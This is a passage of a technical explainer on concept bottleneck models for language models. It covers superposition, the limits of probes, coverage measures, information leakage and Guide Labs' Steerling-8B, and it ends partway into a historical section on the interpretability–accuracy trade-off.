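# Whether any human-chosen concept vocabulary can cover the computation of frontier language models

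## What concept bottlenecks are and why people want them

A concept bottleneck is a layer in a neural network whose units each stand for a concept, and later layers receive information only from those units. In a network that grades knee X-rays, one unit might stand for bone spurs and another for a narrowed joint space. A doctor can read the units, see which ones produced the grade, and overwrite any that are wrong. A concept here is an idea that a person with the right expertise can recognise, and the network's concept vocabulary is the list of concepts its units stand for. Researchers developed concept bottlenecks for images and have since tried them on language models, the networks behind chatbots, where the concept vocabulary has to cover anything people write about.

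### From tokens to next-token scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and then a feed-forward network transforms the list at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the numbers already there. The list at one position in one layer is called a hidden state. In "she rowed to the bank", "bank" has the same embedding as it would in a sentence about money, but after a few layers its hidden state also reflects the rowing.

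The last step is simple. The output head is a table W with one row of numbers for every token the model can produce. To score a candidate token y, the model multiplies the final hidden state h with row W_y entry by entry and adds up the products:

ℓ_y = h · W_y

This score is the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. This objective doesn't reward hidden states that people can read.

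The output head is linear, so if h is a sum of parts, every logit is the sum of those parts' contributions. Much of the appeal of concept bottlenecks for language models comes from this property.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a pattern in the hidden state that the model computes with, whether or not anyone has a name for it. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so one number in a layer often doesn't track a single feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) instead treats features as directions. The hidden state is then roughly a weighted sum, h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where w₁ is the direction of feature 1 and f₁ is how strongly it is present. The best-known evidence for this is older and comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result near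 "queen".

Elhage and colleagues decided against defining a feature as a property that humans understand, so a feature need not be a concept. They pointed out that AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein structures, might rely on a chemical structure that no human initially understands.

A hidden state can also represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with d. Using these directions causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, but this matters little if most features are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when the features were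 usually present, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90 percent of the time.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller example, in which a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two independent features that are each 0 or 1. A decoder that reads a positive h as feature 1 and a negative h as feature 2 is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel out. If each is present 1 percent of the time, this decoder recovers about 99 percent of the variance of each feature. A linear readout recovers at most 50 percent, however rare the features are.

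These are toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much carries over to real ones. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also notes that some features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Still, no one can tell from the size of a hidden state how long a list of its features would have to be.

### The original model: knees and birds

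Early concept-based systems recognised faces and animals around 2009, but neural networks trained to go straight from image to answer soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the approach by splitting a network into two maps. The first, g, takes an input x, such as an image, and predicts the values of k concepts, ĉ = g(x). The second, f, predicts the answer from those values alone, ŷ = f(ĉ), so the answer depends on the image only through those k numbers.

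Training needs examples that carry both the right answer and the right concept values, and it uses two losses. The concept loss measures how far the predicted concepts are from the true ones, and the task loss measures how far the answer is from the right answer. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes. An independent bottleneck trains g on the concept loss and, separately, trains f on the true concept values. A sequential bottleneck trains g first and then trains f on g's predictions. A joint bottleneck trains both maps at once to minimise

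task loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero the network becomes an ordinary one again, and its units are free to mean anything.

The knee task used 36,369 X-rays, with ten clinical concepts and a four-level grade for the severity of arthritis. The bird task used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Lower is better in both columns:

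| Model | Knee grade (root mean square error) | Bird species (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the knee task, but it lowered accuracy on the bird task by 2.4 percentage points at best and almost 7 at worst. The knee task is close to an ideal case, because radiologists use those same clinical signs to assign the grade, so the vocabulary already exists. Koh and colleagues thought the method most promising where a standard set of concepts defines the task, but no such set defines predicting the next word of arbitrary text.

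The bottleneck also lets people correct the network by hand. If a radiologist sees that the network has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can change that one value and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by filling in the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with a very small λ, filling in the true values made the grades slightly worse, because the units no longer matched their labels well.

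For cases where the list of concepts is incomplete, Koh and colleagues suggested a side channel, a direct route from the input to the answer that bypasses the concepts. They also recognized that the side channel may carry information about bone spurs, so editing the bone-spur unit would no longer reliably show how changing that concept affects the answer.

### Hard and soft concepts

A hard concept unit passes on only yes or no, while a soft one passes on a probability or an unrestricted score. The sequential and joint bird models passed unrestricted raw scores to f, which helped accuracy. When Koh and colleagues fed f probabilities instead, the joint model's error rose from 19.9 to 22.4 percent. But raw scores make correction awkward because no particular score means "yes" or "no". The researchers had to choose values, and used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the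 5th for "no". Corrections worked better in the model that used probabilities.

A soft unit can also carry information that its label doesn't cover. Researchers call this leakage, and it matters a good deal for language models. A hard unit carries at most one bit, but a soft unit for "black wings" can be 0.71 for one bird and 0.74 for another, and f can learn to use that difference as a hint about the species.

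### What such a layer would offer a language model

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, added a concept layer and a linear output layer to existing language models. To classify texts, they asked ChatGPT for a few hundred relevant concepts per dataset and had a second model score how well each concept matched each text. The resulting models came within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned model on four datasets, and slightly beat it on two of them. But before training, they set a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT had listed that concept under a category other than the text's true one, so the concept labels already contained much of the answer. Without that step, the models trailed the fine-tuned model by roughly 1 to 5 points. The team also built a version that generates text, and used its concept units to detect toxic requests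 and steer replies.

The most ambitious attempt comes from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which the company built and trained with some 33,000 named concepts. Its concept layer sits between the last ordinary layer and the output head, where the arithmetic is linear. Guide Labs can therefore write every logit as a sum:

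ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

The term φ_c(y) is what concept c contributes to the score of token y, and ρ(y) is whatever no concept accounts for.

People want concept bottlenecks because they provide this formula. For any token the model produces, one can use it to list the concepts that raised the token's score, and by how much. It makes monitoring easy, since an operator can watch a handful of units while the model runs. It also makes the immediate effect of an edit predictable. Removing concept c lowers the logit of y by exactly φ_c(y), which one can calculate without running the model again. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition and modifying a model's internal mechanisms among the main goals of the field.

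The layers below the bottleneck remain opaque, so the formula shows which concepts produced a word but not how the model arrived at those concepts. A language model's concept labels also have to come from software, because no team of experts can annotate a trillion tokens. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested image classifiers that got their concept labels from other AI models. Those labels sometimes differed considerably from the experts', and the classifiers could reach correct answers using poor concepts.

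### Why not just use a probe?

Training a probe is an alternative to retraining a language model around a concept layer, and it takes much less compute. A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that a researcher trains on the hidden states of a finished model to predict some concept. If a probe can predict from the hidden state whether a sentence is in the past tense, then the hidden state contains information about tense.

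Finding a concept in a model's activations with a probe does not show that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and did about as well as on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word embeddings, since probes reached only 60 to 63 percent on networks that started from random embeddings.

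Testing whether a model uses a concept requires intervening on that concept. Elazar and colleagues did this by finding a concept's direction with a probe, removing that direction from the hidden states and measuring how much performance changed, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) ran a similar test on small models that had learned to close nested brackets. A probe could read the depth of nesting, but removing that direction did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link from each closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. Further interventions suggested that the decoded depth directions help to steer that attention link, so it would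 be too strong to call depth unused.

The gap also appears in a model of practical size. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness on Google's Gemma-2-9B. They split the hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns such a split without labels. Then they listed the features most aligned with the probe and the features that most affected the model's true/false answer. The two lists shared only about 12 percent of their entries. Deleting shared features flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on the number deleted. Deleting the same number of features found only on the probe's list flipped 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped 1 percent. The contrast was weaker in a check on held-out statements, 12 percent against 8.5, so the probe's own features do have some effect, though less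 than the probe's accuracy would suggest.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on a model's final layer recovered the right answer in 74 percent of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly.

Probes can also err in the opposite direction, by missing information that is there. In the one-number example above, a linear probe misses half of each feature even though both are almost perfectly recoverable. When Koh and colleagues applied linear probes to their standard networks, the probes predicted the concepts less accurately than the bottlenecks did, getting 9 percent of bird attributes wrong instead of 3 percent.

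In a concept bottleneck, later computation receives only the concept values, so it has to use them. Sharkey and colleagues see this as the advantage over probes, but note that it may be impossible to specify every relevant concept in advance. For frontier language models, the most capable of their time, the question is whether any vocabulary of concepts that people choose can cover the computation. If none can, the next question is how much of the shortfall appears as lost capability and how much as information that the labels don't state.

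## What it means for a vocabulary to cover a computation

Coverage is the share of some part of a model's computation that a vocabulary accounts for. This share depends on the part and the measure chosen, so it can range from very low to very high for the same vocabulary.

### Topics, the final step and the layers

The easiest thing for a vocabulary to cover is what a text is about. Guide Labs built a list of concepts called Atlas for this purpose and used it to label its training text in chunks of roughly 150 to 250 tokens. To check the labels, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate 4.9 million of them from 1 to 5 on held-out text. The average was 2.94, and 95.5 percent of chunks averaged at least 2, the score for a concept that is at least minimally present. The labels therefore mostly fit, if loosely, but the test doesn't show how well they cover the topics in the text, because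 it doesn't measure how much of each chunk went unlabelled. Topic coverage also doesn't depend on any particular model, since the same labels could be applied to the same text whichever model was trained on it.

The final step runs from the last hidden state to the output. Steerling-8B's concept layer covers this step because it splits every logit into concept contributions and a remainder. Madsen and colleagues define coverage for this step, requiring that the concepts account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction and that the developer report the rest. They add that their kind of interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency".

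The remaining computation, in the layers that produce the last hidden state, is by far the largest part. Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer holds about 4 percent of Steerling-8B's parameters and would hold under 1 percent at frontier scale. They rightly present this as a low overhead, but it also means that nearly all the parameters are outside the layer with named concepts.

A vocabulary can cover the topics and the final step while leaving the earlier layers unchanged. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a way to do this. The method projects a finished network's hidden states onto a set of concept directions and trains only a new linear predictor on the result. If this lowers accuracy, a second linear predictor works from the full hidden state to make up the difference. The method doesn't retrain the original network, which therefore remains as opaque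 as it was before.

Suppose a language model completes "17 × 6 =" with "102". A concept layer could show that "multiplication" and "numbers just above one hundred" raised that token's score, and the contributions of all the concepts could sum exactly to the score. The model may have recalled the product, or it may have added 60 and 42. Both routes can end in the same hidden state, in which case the concept readout would not show which one the model used.

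Covering the layers would require names for the intermediate results and an account of how each produces the next. Researchers who attempt this treat the model as a graph of computational steps. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) search for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates the full model's output. They found that a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, can reproduce the highest-probability part of the output distribution. *Circuit Tracing* replaces the feed-forward networks of an 18-layer model with a more readable substitute and traces individual steps on one prompt at a time.

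One test for such a subgraph, or circuit, is faithfulness. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls a circuit faithful if, with the rest of the model removed, it still performs a task about as well as the whole model. The test covers only one task, and a circuit can pass it even if nobody can name its parts.

### Who does the choosing

"Human-chosen" can mean several things too. In the strictest sense, experts write the list, as with the ten clinical signs in the knee model. But experts don't always write the most useful list. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) reports significantly better image classification with attributes suggested by a language model than with attributes designed by people.

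Atlas is a list that a language model generated and people then checked. Mistral-Small, an open model, tagged 44 million chunks of text, which gave about 14 million distinct tags. Software grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity, and Guide Labs discarded roughly 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral-Small named the rest, and several rounds of merging near-duplicates reduced the list to 33,732 entries. Only about 126 of these, mostly for tone and for mentions of demographic groups, come from lists that Guide Labs defined itself.

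The human check was small. For 100 concepts, nine annotators saw only the words most typical of the concept's chunks and tried to name it. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 percent of their responses and were incoherent in 17 percent. Eight annotators then rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names taken from nearby but different concepts 2.72 or less. So the machine's names were at least as good as people's for the concepts tested, but people chose almost none of the concepts on the list. The check also covers only words in the text, so it can't show what Steerling-8B's units respond to.

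Researchers can also find the units first and name them afterwards. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes methods that factor a table of hidden states into directions and label them later. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a language model that can also read images to name the units. In this approach, people can decide what to call the distinctions but not which ones are included, and the names can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that matches every "stop" scored well on an automated test, although it is far too broad.

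In the loosest sense, a vocabulary has no fixed list of concepts. Each hidden state is described in sentences written for it, and people choose only the language.

An answer for one of these senses doesn't carry over to the others. If a list written by experts can't cover a computation, sentences still might. A dictionary of discovered units may cover more than Atlas simply because nobody required its entries to mean anything beforehand.

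### Four measures and their gaps

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score for classifiers. They take the concept scores at some layer, train a small network to rebuild the hidden state from them, and pass the result through the rest of the original model. Then

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

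On film reviews, four concepts scored 0.97. The classifier was 90 percent accurate, so if guessing is right 50 percent of the time, predictions from the concepts alone were about 89 percent accurate. But two of the concepts grouped phrases of complaint, with words like "worst" and "awful", and the other two leaned positive. Since the classifier only sorted reviews into negative and positive, these concepts come close to restating the answer.

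Completeness also doesn't add up concept by concept. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of m independent yes/no concepts are present. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the output, so any m − 1 of the concepts together have a completeness of 0. The score doesn't depend on whether the concepts are meaningful to people, either. Under very strict assumptions, principal component analysis, which picks the directions along which the hidden states vary most, maximises a closely related score, but Yeh and colleagues note that these directions are hard for people to interpret.

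For reconstructions of a hidden state, a common measure is variance explained. It compares the hidden state h with its reconstruction ĥ:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average hidden state. This weighs each direction by how much the hidden states vary along it, whether or not later computation uses it. A small error in a direction that the output depends on can do more harm than a large error elsewhere. There is also a degenerate way to get a perfect score. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have an entry for every possible hidden state. It would reconstruct everything with one active entry at a time and have no structure at all.

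Researchers measure how the reconstruction affects predictions by substituting it for the hidden state, running the rest of the model, and recording the loss. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss recovered is a scale from 0 percent, the loss when the hidden state is all zeros, to 100 percent, the model's normal loss. Zeroing the hidden state raises the loss so much that a score near 100 percent can still mean a substantial increase over the normal loss. Suppose the normal loss is 2 and the loss after zeroing is 12. Recovering 98 percent then leaves a loss of 2.2, which is 10 percent above normal. When Gao and colleagues tested a dictionary on GPT-4, it recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, but the model predicted only about as well as one trained with 10 percent of the compute.

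Madsen and colleagues measure the share of logit magnitude. Besides its named concepts, Steerling-8B has about three times as many units that it learned without labels, plus a residual term for what both groups leave over. Each of these adds something to the logit of a token, and the measure is

share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

The unnamed units count fully toward the score, so a model could score 100 percent without using any named concepts. Deleting the residual also guarantees a score of 100 percent, whatever the units mean.

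Because the share uses absolute values, it also counts contributions that cancel each other out. If the named concepts contribute 6, the unnamed units −5 and the residual 1, the share is 11/12, or 92 percent, yet the residual supplies half of the final logit of 2. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a unit that adds 5 to every token's logit raises the share without changing any prediction.

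### Restating a loss as compute

A loss of 2.2 instead of 2 is hard to interpret on its own, so Gao and colleagues ask how much training compute an ordinary model would need to reach a loss of 2.2. The difference between that and the compute actually used expresses the increase in loss as an amount of compute.

The conversion needs a scaling law. For ordinary models that predict text from left to right, Madsen and colleagues fitted a loss that falls as compute to the power −0.06. If a bottleneck raises the loss by a fraction x, and the model with the bottleneck improves with compute at the same rate, making up the difference takes

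(1 + x)^(1/0.06)

times the compute. The exponent is about 16.7, so small losses get expensive. A loss that is 1 percent higher needs about 1.18 times the compute, and one that is 5 percent higher needs about 2.25 times.

This calculation ignores irreducible loss, the part that more compute can't remove because text is partly unpredictable. Madsen and colleagues estimate it at 1.857 for the same models, with a 90 percent interval from about 1.52 to 1.93. Near that floor, 1 percent of the total loss is much more than 1 percent of the loss that compute can still reduce. For illustration only, the last column below assumes a normal loss of 2.2 whose reducible part is proportional to compute to the power −0.15.

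| Rise in loss | Compute needed, ignoring irreducible loss | Compute needed, with a floor of 1.857 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.18× | 1.5× |
| 2% | 1.4× | 2.2× |
| 5% | 2.25× | 6.4× |
| 10% | 4.9× | 27× |

The fit of −0.06 comes from training runs of at most about 10²⁰ operations, and training Steerling-8B took about 760 times that many. Frontier models should be closer to the lowest achievable loss than those small runs were, so the simple conversion probably understates how much compute a given percentage increase in loss represents for them.

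Average loss can also miss damage to particular abilities. Late in Steerling-8B's pretraining, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by roughly a quarter from its peak while its loss on held-out text stayed about level.

### Capacity is not the obstacle

A few dozen active concepts may look like too narrow a channel for everything a language model needs to pass on. Counting suggests otherwise. In the last stage of their scaling experiments, Madsen and colleagues kept only the 32 strongest named concepts at each position. The number of ways to choose 32 concepts from 33,000 is about 10¹⁰⁹, and

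log₂ (33,000 choose 32) ≈ 363 bits

Steerling-8B's tokenizer has about 100,000 tokens, so naming one takes log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits. The choice of which concepts are active can carry up to 363 bits. Real text would use far fewer combinations, because concepts tend to occur together, but a twentieth of that capacity would be enough to name the token. The comparison is also rough because the model outputs a probability for every token, and specifying all of those takes more than 17 bits. However, the 363 bits leave out the strength of each active concept, which can carry a good deal more information.

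Two concepts would be enough to identify each token. There are about 544 million pairs, so one could assign each token its own pair, regardless of meaning. "Ranked-choice voting" plus "Mediterranean cuisine" could stand for "the". A decoder for this code would recover every token perfectly, even though nearly every label would be false. Good prediction through a bottleneck therefore can't by itself rule out such a code, although Steerling-8B's linear output head limits the codes it can read, and its training penalises units that deviate from their labels.

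Experiments with images show that labels can matter very little. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* scores photographs of birds on how well they match each phrase in a list, then classifies the birds from those scores. Random English words worked as well as attributes written by GPT-3 when the list had 512 phrases, but did much worse when it had 64.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. If a linear classifier can separate the classes in a d-dimensional space, it can very probably still separate them after the data are projected onto random concept directions, once the number of directions is on the order of d. Enough random directions preserve all the information, and the classifier can undo the mixing. The largest model in Madsen and colleagues' scaling experiments has 3,840-dimensional hidden states, so a list of 33,000 concepts is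 well above that threshold if the classifier receives all the scores. If only 32 concepts are kept active, this argument no longer applies, but the counting argument still does.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a starker case, using synthetic data whose concepts were designed to carry no information about the right answer. A network with soft concept units still reached high accuracy. With hard units, accuracy fell to near 50 percent, as expected with uninformative concepts.

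*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation sufficient if it keeps all the information about the thing of interest, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. These terms help separate coverage from the truth of the labels. Coverage measures test whether the units are sufficient for the model's output. For a label to be true, its unit should also be minimal, so a unit called "bone spurs" should carry information only about bone spurs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that, because of leakage, checking that each unit predicts its concept accurately doesn't show that the unit is minimal.

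## The argument that every chosen vocabulary either costs capability or leaks

The main objection to concept bottlenecks for language models is that no vocabulary people choose will make the units both sufficient and minimal. It runs as follows:

1. The hidden states of a capable model contain distinctions that the concepts in the vocabulary don't express.
2. Some of those distinctions help to predict the next token.
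3. If the labels are true, each concept unit passes on only what its label states.
4. Later computation receives nothing except the concept units.
5. So either the model predicts worse than it could, or the missing distinctions get through in units whose labels don't mention them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to avoid it has to deny one of them.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* puts the premise about labels into a formula. Let X be the input, C_j the true value of concept j and Z_j the unit for that concept. The unit passes on only what its label states if

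I(Z_j; X | C_j) = 0

The conditional mutual information I(A; B | C) measures how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A for someone who already knows C. Here, a value of zero means that the unit is minimal. A minimal unit doesn't have to be yes/no. A unit for formality can output 0.7 for a fairly formal text, because formality comes in degrees.

### What a missing distinction costs

Let Y be the next token, H the hidden state at the bottleneck, and C the values of all the concepts, which the model computes from H. For any information Z that the output head receives, let L(Z) be the uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* explains that the head's average loss is L(Z) plus a penalty for predicted probabilities that differ from the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so the average loss can't fall below L(Z).

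By definition, the information that H adds about the next token for someone who already has C is

I(Y; H | C) = L(C) − L(C, H)

Anyone who knows H can work out C, so L(C, H) is the same as L(H), and therefore

L(C) − L(H) = I(Y; H | C)

Replacing the hidden state with the concepts raises the best achievable loss by exactly this amount. The increase is zero only if the concepts contain everything the hidden state contains about the next token. The increase equals I(Y; H) − I(Y; C), by the same chain rule that *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) uses to simplify its training objective.

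Retraining the layers below the bottleneck can make them detect the concepts more accurately, but it can't push the loss below L(C) unless the units come to encode something other than their labeled concepts. If the labels are true and exact, the text alone determines the value of every concept, and therefore L(C).

For a worked example, suppose that half of all contexts are instructions for painting a wall, and that the vocabulary has one concept for them. Half of these instructions are British and half American. The next word is always "colour" in the British ones and "color" in the American ones, and no other concept tells the two apart. A model that can use the whole hidden state predicts the word with certainty. A model that has only the concepts can do no better than to give each spelling a probability of one half, which costs ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the nat is the unit of loss when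 the logarithm is the natural one). The other contexts lose nothing, so the average loss rises by

0.5 × ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats

For a model with a normal loss of 2.2, making up for this would take about 11 times the compute ignoring irreducible loss, or about 100 times with the floor of 1.857 assumed earlier. Joint training can avoid this extra compute. The painting unit can settle at 0.9 for British instructions and 0.8 for American ones, and an output head that uses the difference recovers the whole 0.35 nats. The unit is still labeled "painting a wall", but it now also encodes the country.

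In real text, no single distinction matters this often. Hiding one that decides the next word at one position in 10,000 raises the average loss by about 0.00007 nats, which is too little to notice, though hiding 5,000 separate distinctions of that size would again raise it by 0.35. The increase is also much smaller when a distinction only shifts the odds. If British writers chose "colour" 60 percent of the time and American writers 40 percent, hiding the country would raise the loss by 0.01 nats instead of 0.35. So the argument shows that an incomplete vocabulary raises the loss, but the amount depends on how many small distinctions are missing and how much each one matters.

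The loss of accuracy can be large when a vocabulary is very incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* reports an experiment on the bird photographs with networks trained on 22 of the 112 attributes, chosen at random. A bottleneck trained to minimize leakage classified the species correctly 47.6 percent of the time. A network with the same 22 concepts and 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3 percent.

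### Adding a side channel and reporting it

Those 500 units are a side channel, which denies that later computation receives only the concepts. If R is whatever the side channel carries, the floor becomes

L(C, R) = L(C) − I(Y; R | C)

If a side channel carries everything the concepts miss, the loss returns to L(H) and every label can stay true. In the painting example, one unnamed unit that separates British from American instructions would be enough.

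Unnamed units make the explanation less complete. For the word "colour", the readout would list "painting a wall" and an unnamed unit, which alone would determine the spelling. Developers can report how much each contributed, but readers still wouldn't learn what the unnamed unit detected.

Networks also use side channels more than they need to. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measured this for image classifiers by replacing the side channel's output with something that doesn't depend on the image. Its Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images whose prediction stays the same. Networks trained only for accuracy scored low, even when adding two handwritten digits, where the named concepts were enough to work out the sum.

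When Debot and Marra penalised this reliance during training, networks with a flexible final step solved the adding task almost without the side channel. They also trained a linear classifier to classify celebrities' faces as young or not, a task for which the concepts were not sufficient. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed units. Adding it moved the large weights to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell from 84.94 to 84.75 percent. Heavy use of a side channel is therefore weak evidence that the vocabulary is incomplete, since the network may be using the unnamed units for information that the concepts already supply.

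Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that leakage is worth accepting. A strict bottleneck with an incomplete concept list can explain only as much of the task as its concepts cover, and it is also less accurate. He calls extra information benign if it makes up for what the concepts miss and stays separate from the part of each unit that people edit. To encourage this, he trained the network with 500 unnamed units to predict the species correctly after he had filled in the true concept values. He then compared the network's five largest weights for each species with those of the strict bottleneck. On average, they had 4.3 in common, compared with 4.5 for two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starts and only 2.0 for the network without the extra training. So a network can have a large side channel and still use its named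 concepts much as a strict bottleneck would.

Steerling-8B avoids the problem in the same way. Its concept layer divides the hidden state into named contributions, unnamed contributions and a residual term, which add up to the original. The output head therefore loses no information, and I(Y; H | C) does not limit the model's predictions. When Guide Labs removed the residual from a smaller test model, predictions became clearly and persistently worse, so the company kept it in Steerling-8B.

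### Combining and adding concepts

A vocabulary can express a distinction by combining concepts, even if the distinction has no entry of its own. A vocabulary with no concept for "British painting instructions" may still have "painting a wall" and "British spelling", which together express it. For the first premise to hold, the model must use distinctions that no combination of the vocabulary's concepts expresses, which is much harder to show than that some feature lacks its own entry.

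However, the output head must also be able to use the combination. In an example from Debot and Marra, the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the answer completely, so I(Y; H | C) is zero. But a linear classifier adds up a separate contribution from each concept, and no such sum gets all four cases right. The same problem appeared in their adding task, where classifiers with a linear final step were accurate only when they depended almost entirely on the side channel.

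This matters for Steerling-8B because its linear output head lets Guide Labs write each logit as a sum of contributions. If a bottleneck of this kind performs badly, the cause may be that the head can't combine the concepts properly, even though people have words for everything it needs. Adding a concept for the combination, such as "exactly one of these two", would fix the example. A more flexible head would also fix it, but then each logit would no longer be a simple sum of contributions.

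The vocabulary can also grow. Adding a concept D lowers the floor by I(Y; D | C), which is never negative. Proving that one list is incomplete therefore doesn't prove that every later list will be, although each addition may recover less than the one before.

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to detect that a concept vocabulary is missing something. Their example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but on a round Earth, going deeper below the surface shortens both, which makes no sense to someone with no concept of depth. To find such contradictions in a model, they compare the directions of the known concepts with directions that a sparse autoencoder found without labels, and flag pairs of known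 concepts whose relation to each other conflicts with their relations to a third direction.

In 50 simulations of each world, the test gave significantly higher scores on a round Earth than on a flat one when it weighted directions by their effect on the prediction. Ordinary geometric similarity did not separate the two worlds. Parisini and colleagues also report that adding the missing concept reorganised the known ones in real language and vision tasks. But a low score doesn't show that a list of concepts is complete. The task was to judge whether a treasure lay within a given distance, so depth mattered in the flat world too, but it produced no contradiction there because it had no effect on the two known distances. Someone also has to work out what any direction the test finds means.

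### Where the bottleneck sits and what people ask of it

The claim that every chosen vocabulary loses capability or leaks is false at a language model's input and output. The input tokens are readable, and they determine everything the model computes. At the output, one could build a bottleneck with one unit for each token the model can produce, each labelled "the probability the model gives to this token". This bottleneck would lose nothing and its labels would be true, but it would explain nothing because it only repeats the prediction.

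Steerling-8B's concept layer is close to the output. Only the output head uses it, so its concepts need to distinguish two hidden states only if those states require different next-token probabilities. A bottleneck in a middle layer would have to preserve more, because attention gives later positions access to the hidden states there. Its concepts would also have to carry information that helps predict words several paragraphs later. A small loss of capability at the last layer is therefore weak evidence that the loss would be small in the middle layers, where most of the computation that people want explained takes place.

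Another reply is that the part of the computation a vocabulary leaves unnamed may not matter for the questions people ask. A vocabulary that misses every distinction a chatbot uses to place commas could still be enough to check whether it is giving medical advice. This reply is good when the question is known in advance and someone has checked that the relevant concepts work. It is weaker for open-ended monitoring, where the operator wants to find problems that nobody has listed.

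The information-theoretic loss doesn't settle this, because it measures only how much a distinction helps prediction on average. Hiding a distinction that decides one word in a million raises the average loss by about 0.0000007 nats. If that word determines whether a program contains a security hole, a vocabulary could omit the distinction with no measurable loss of capability and still miss what the operator most needed to see.

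### Rudin, Olah and whether the gap grows

The belief that making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy is older than these experiments. DARPA, the US military's research agency, included a chart of the trade-off in its call for work on explainable AI. Rudin (2018) objected in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes, and called the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth.

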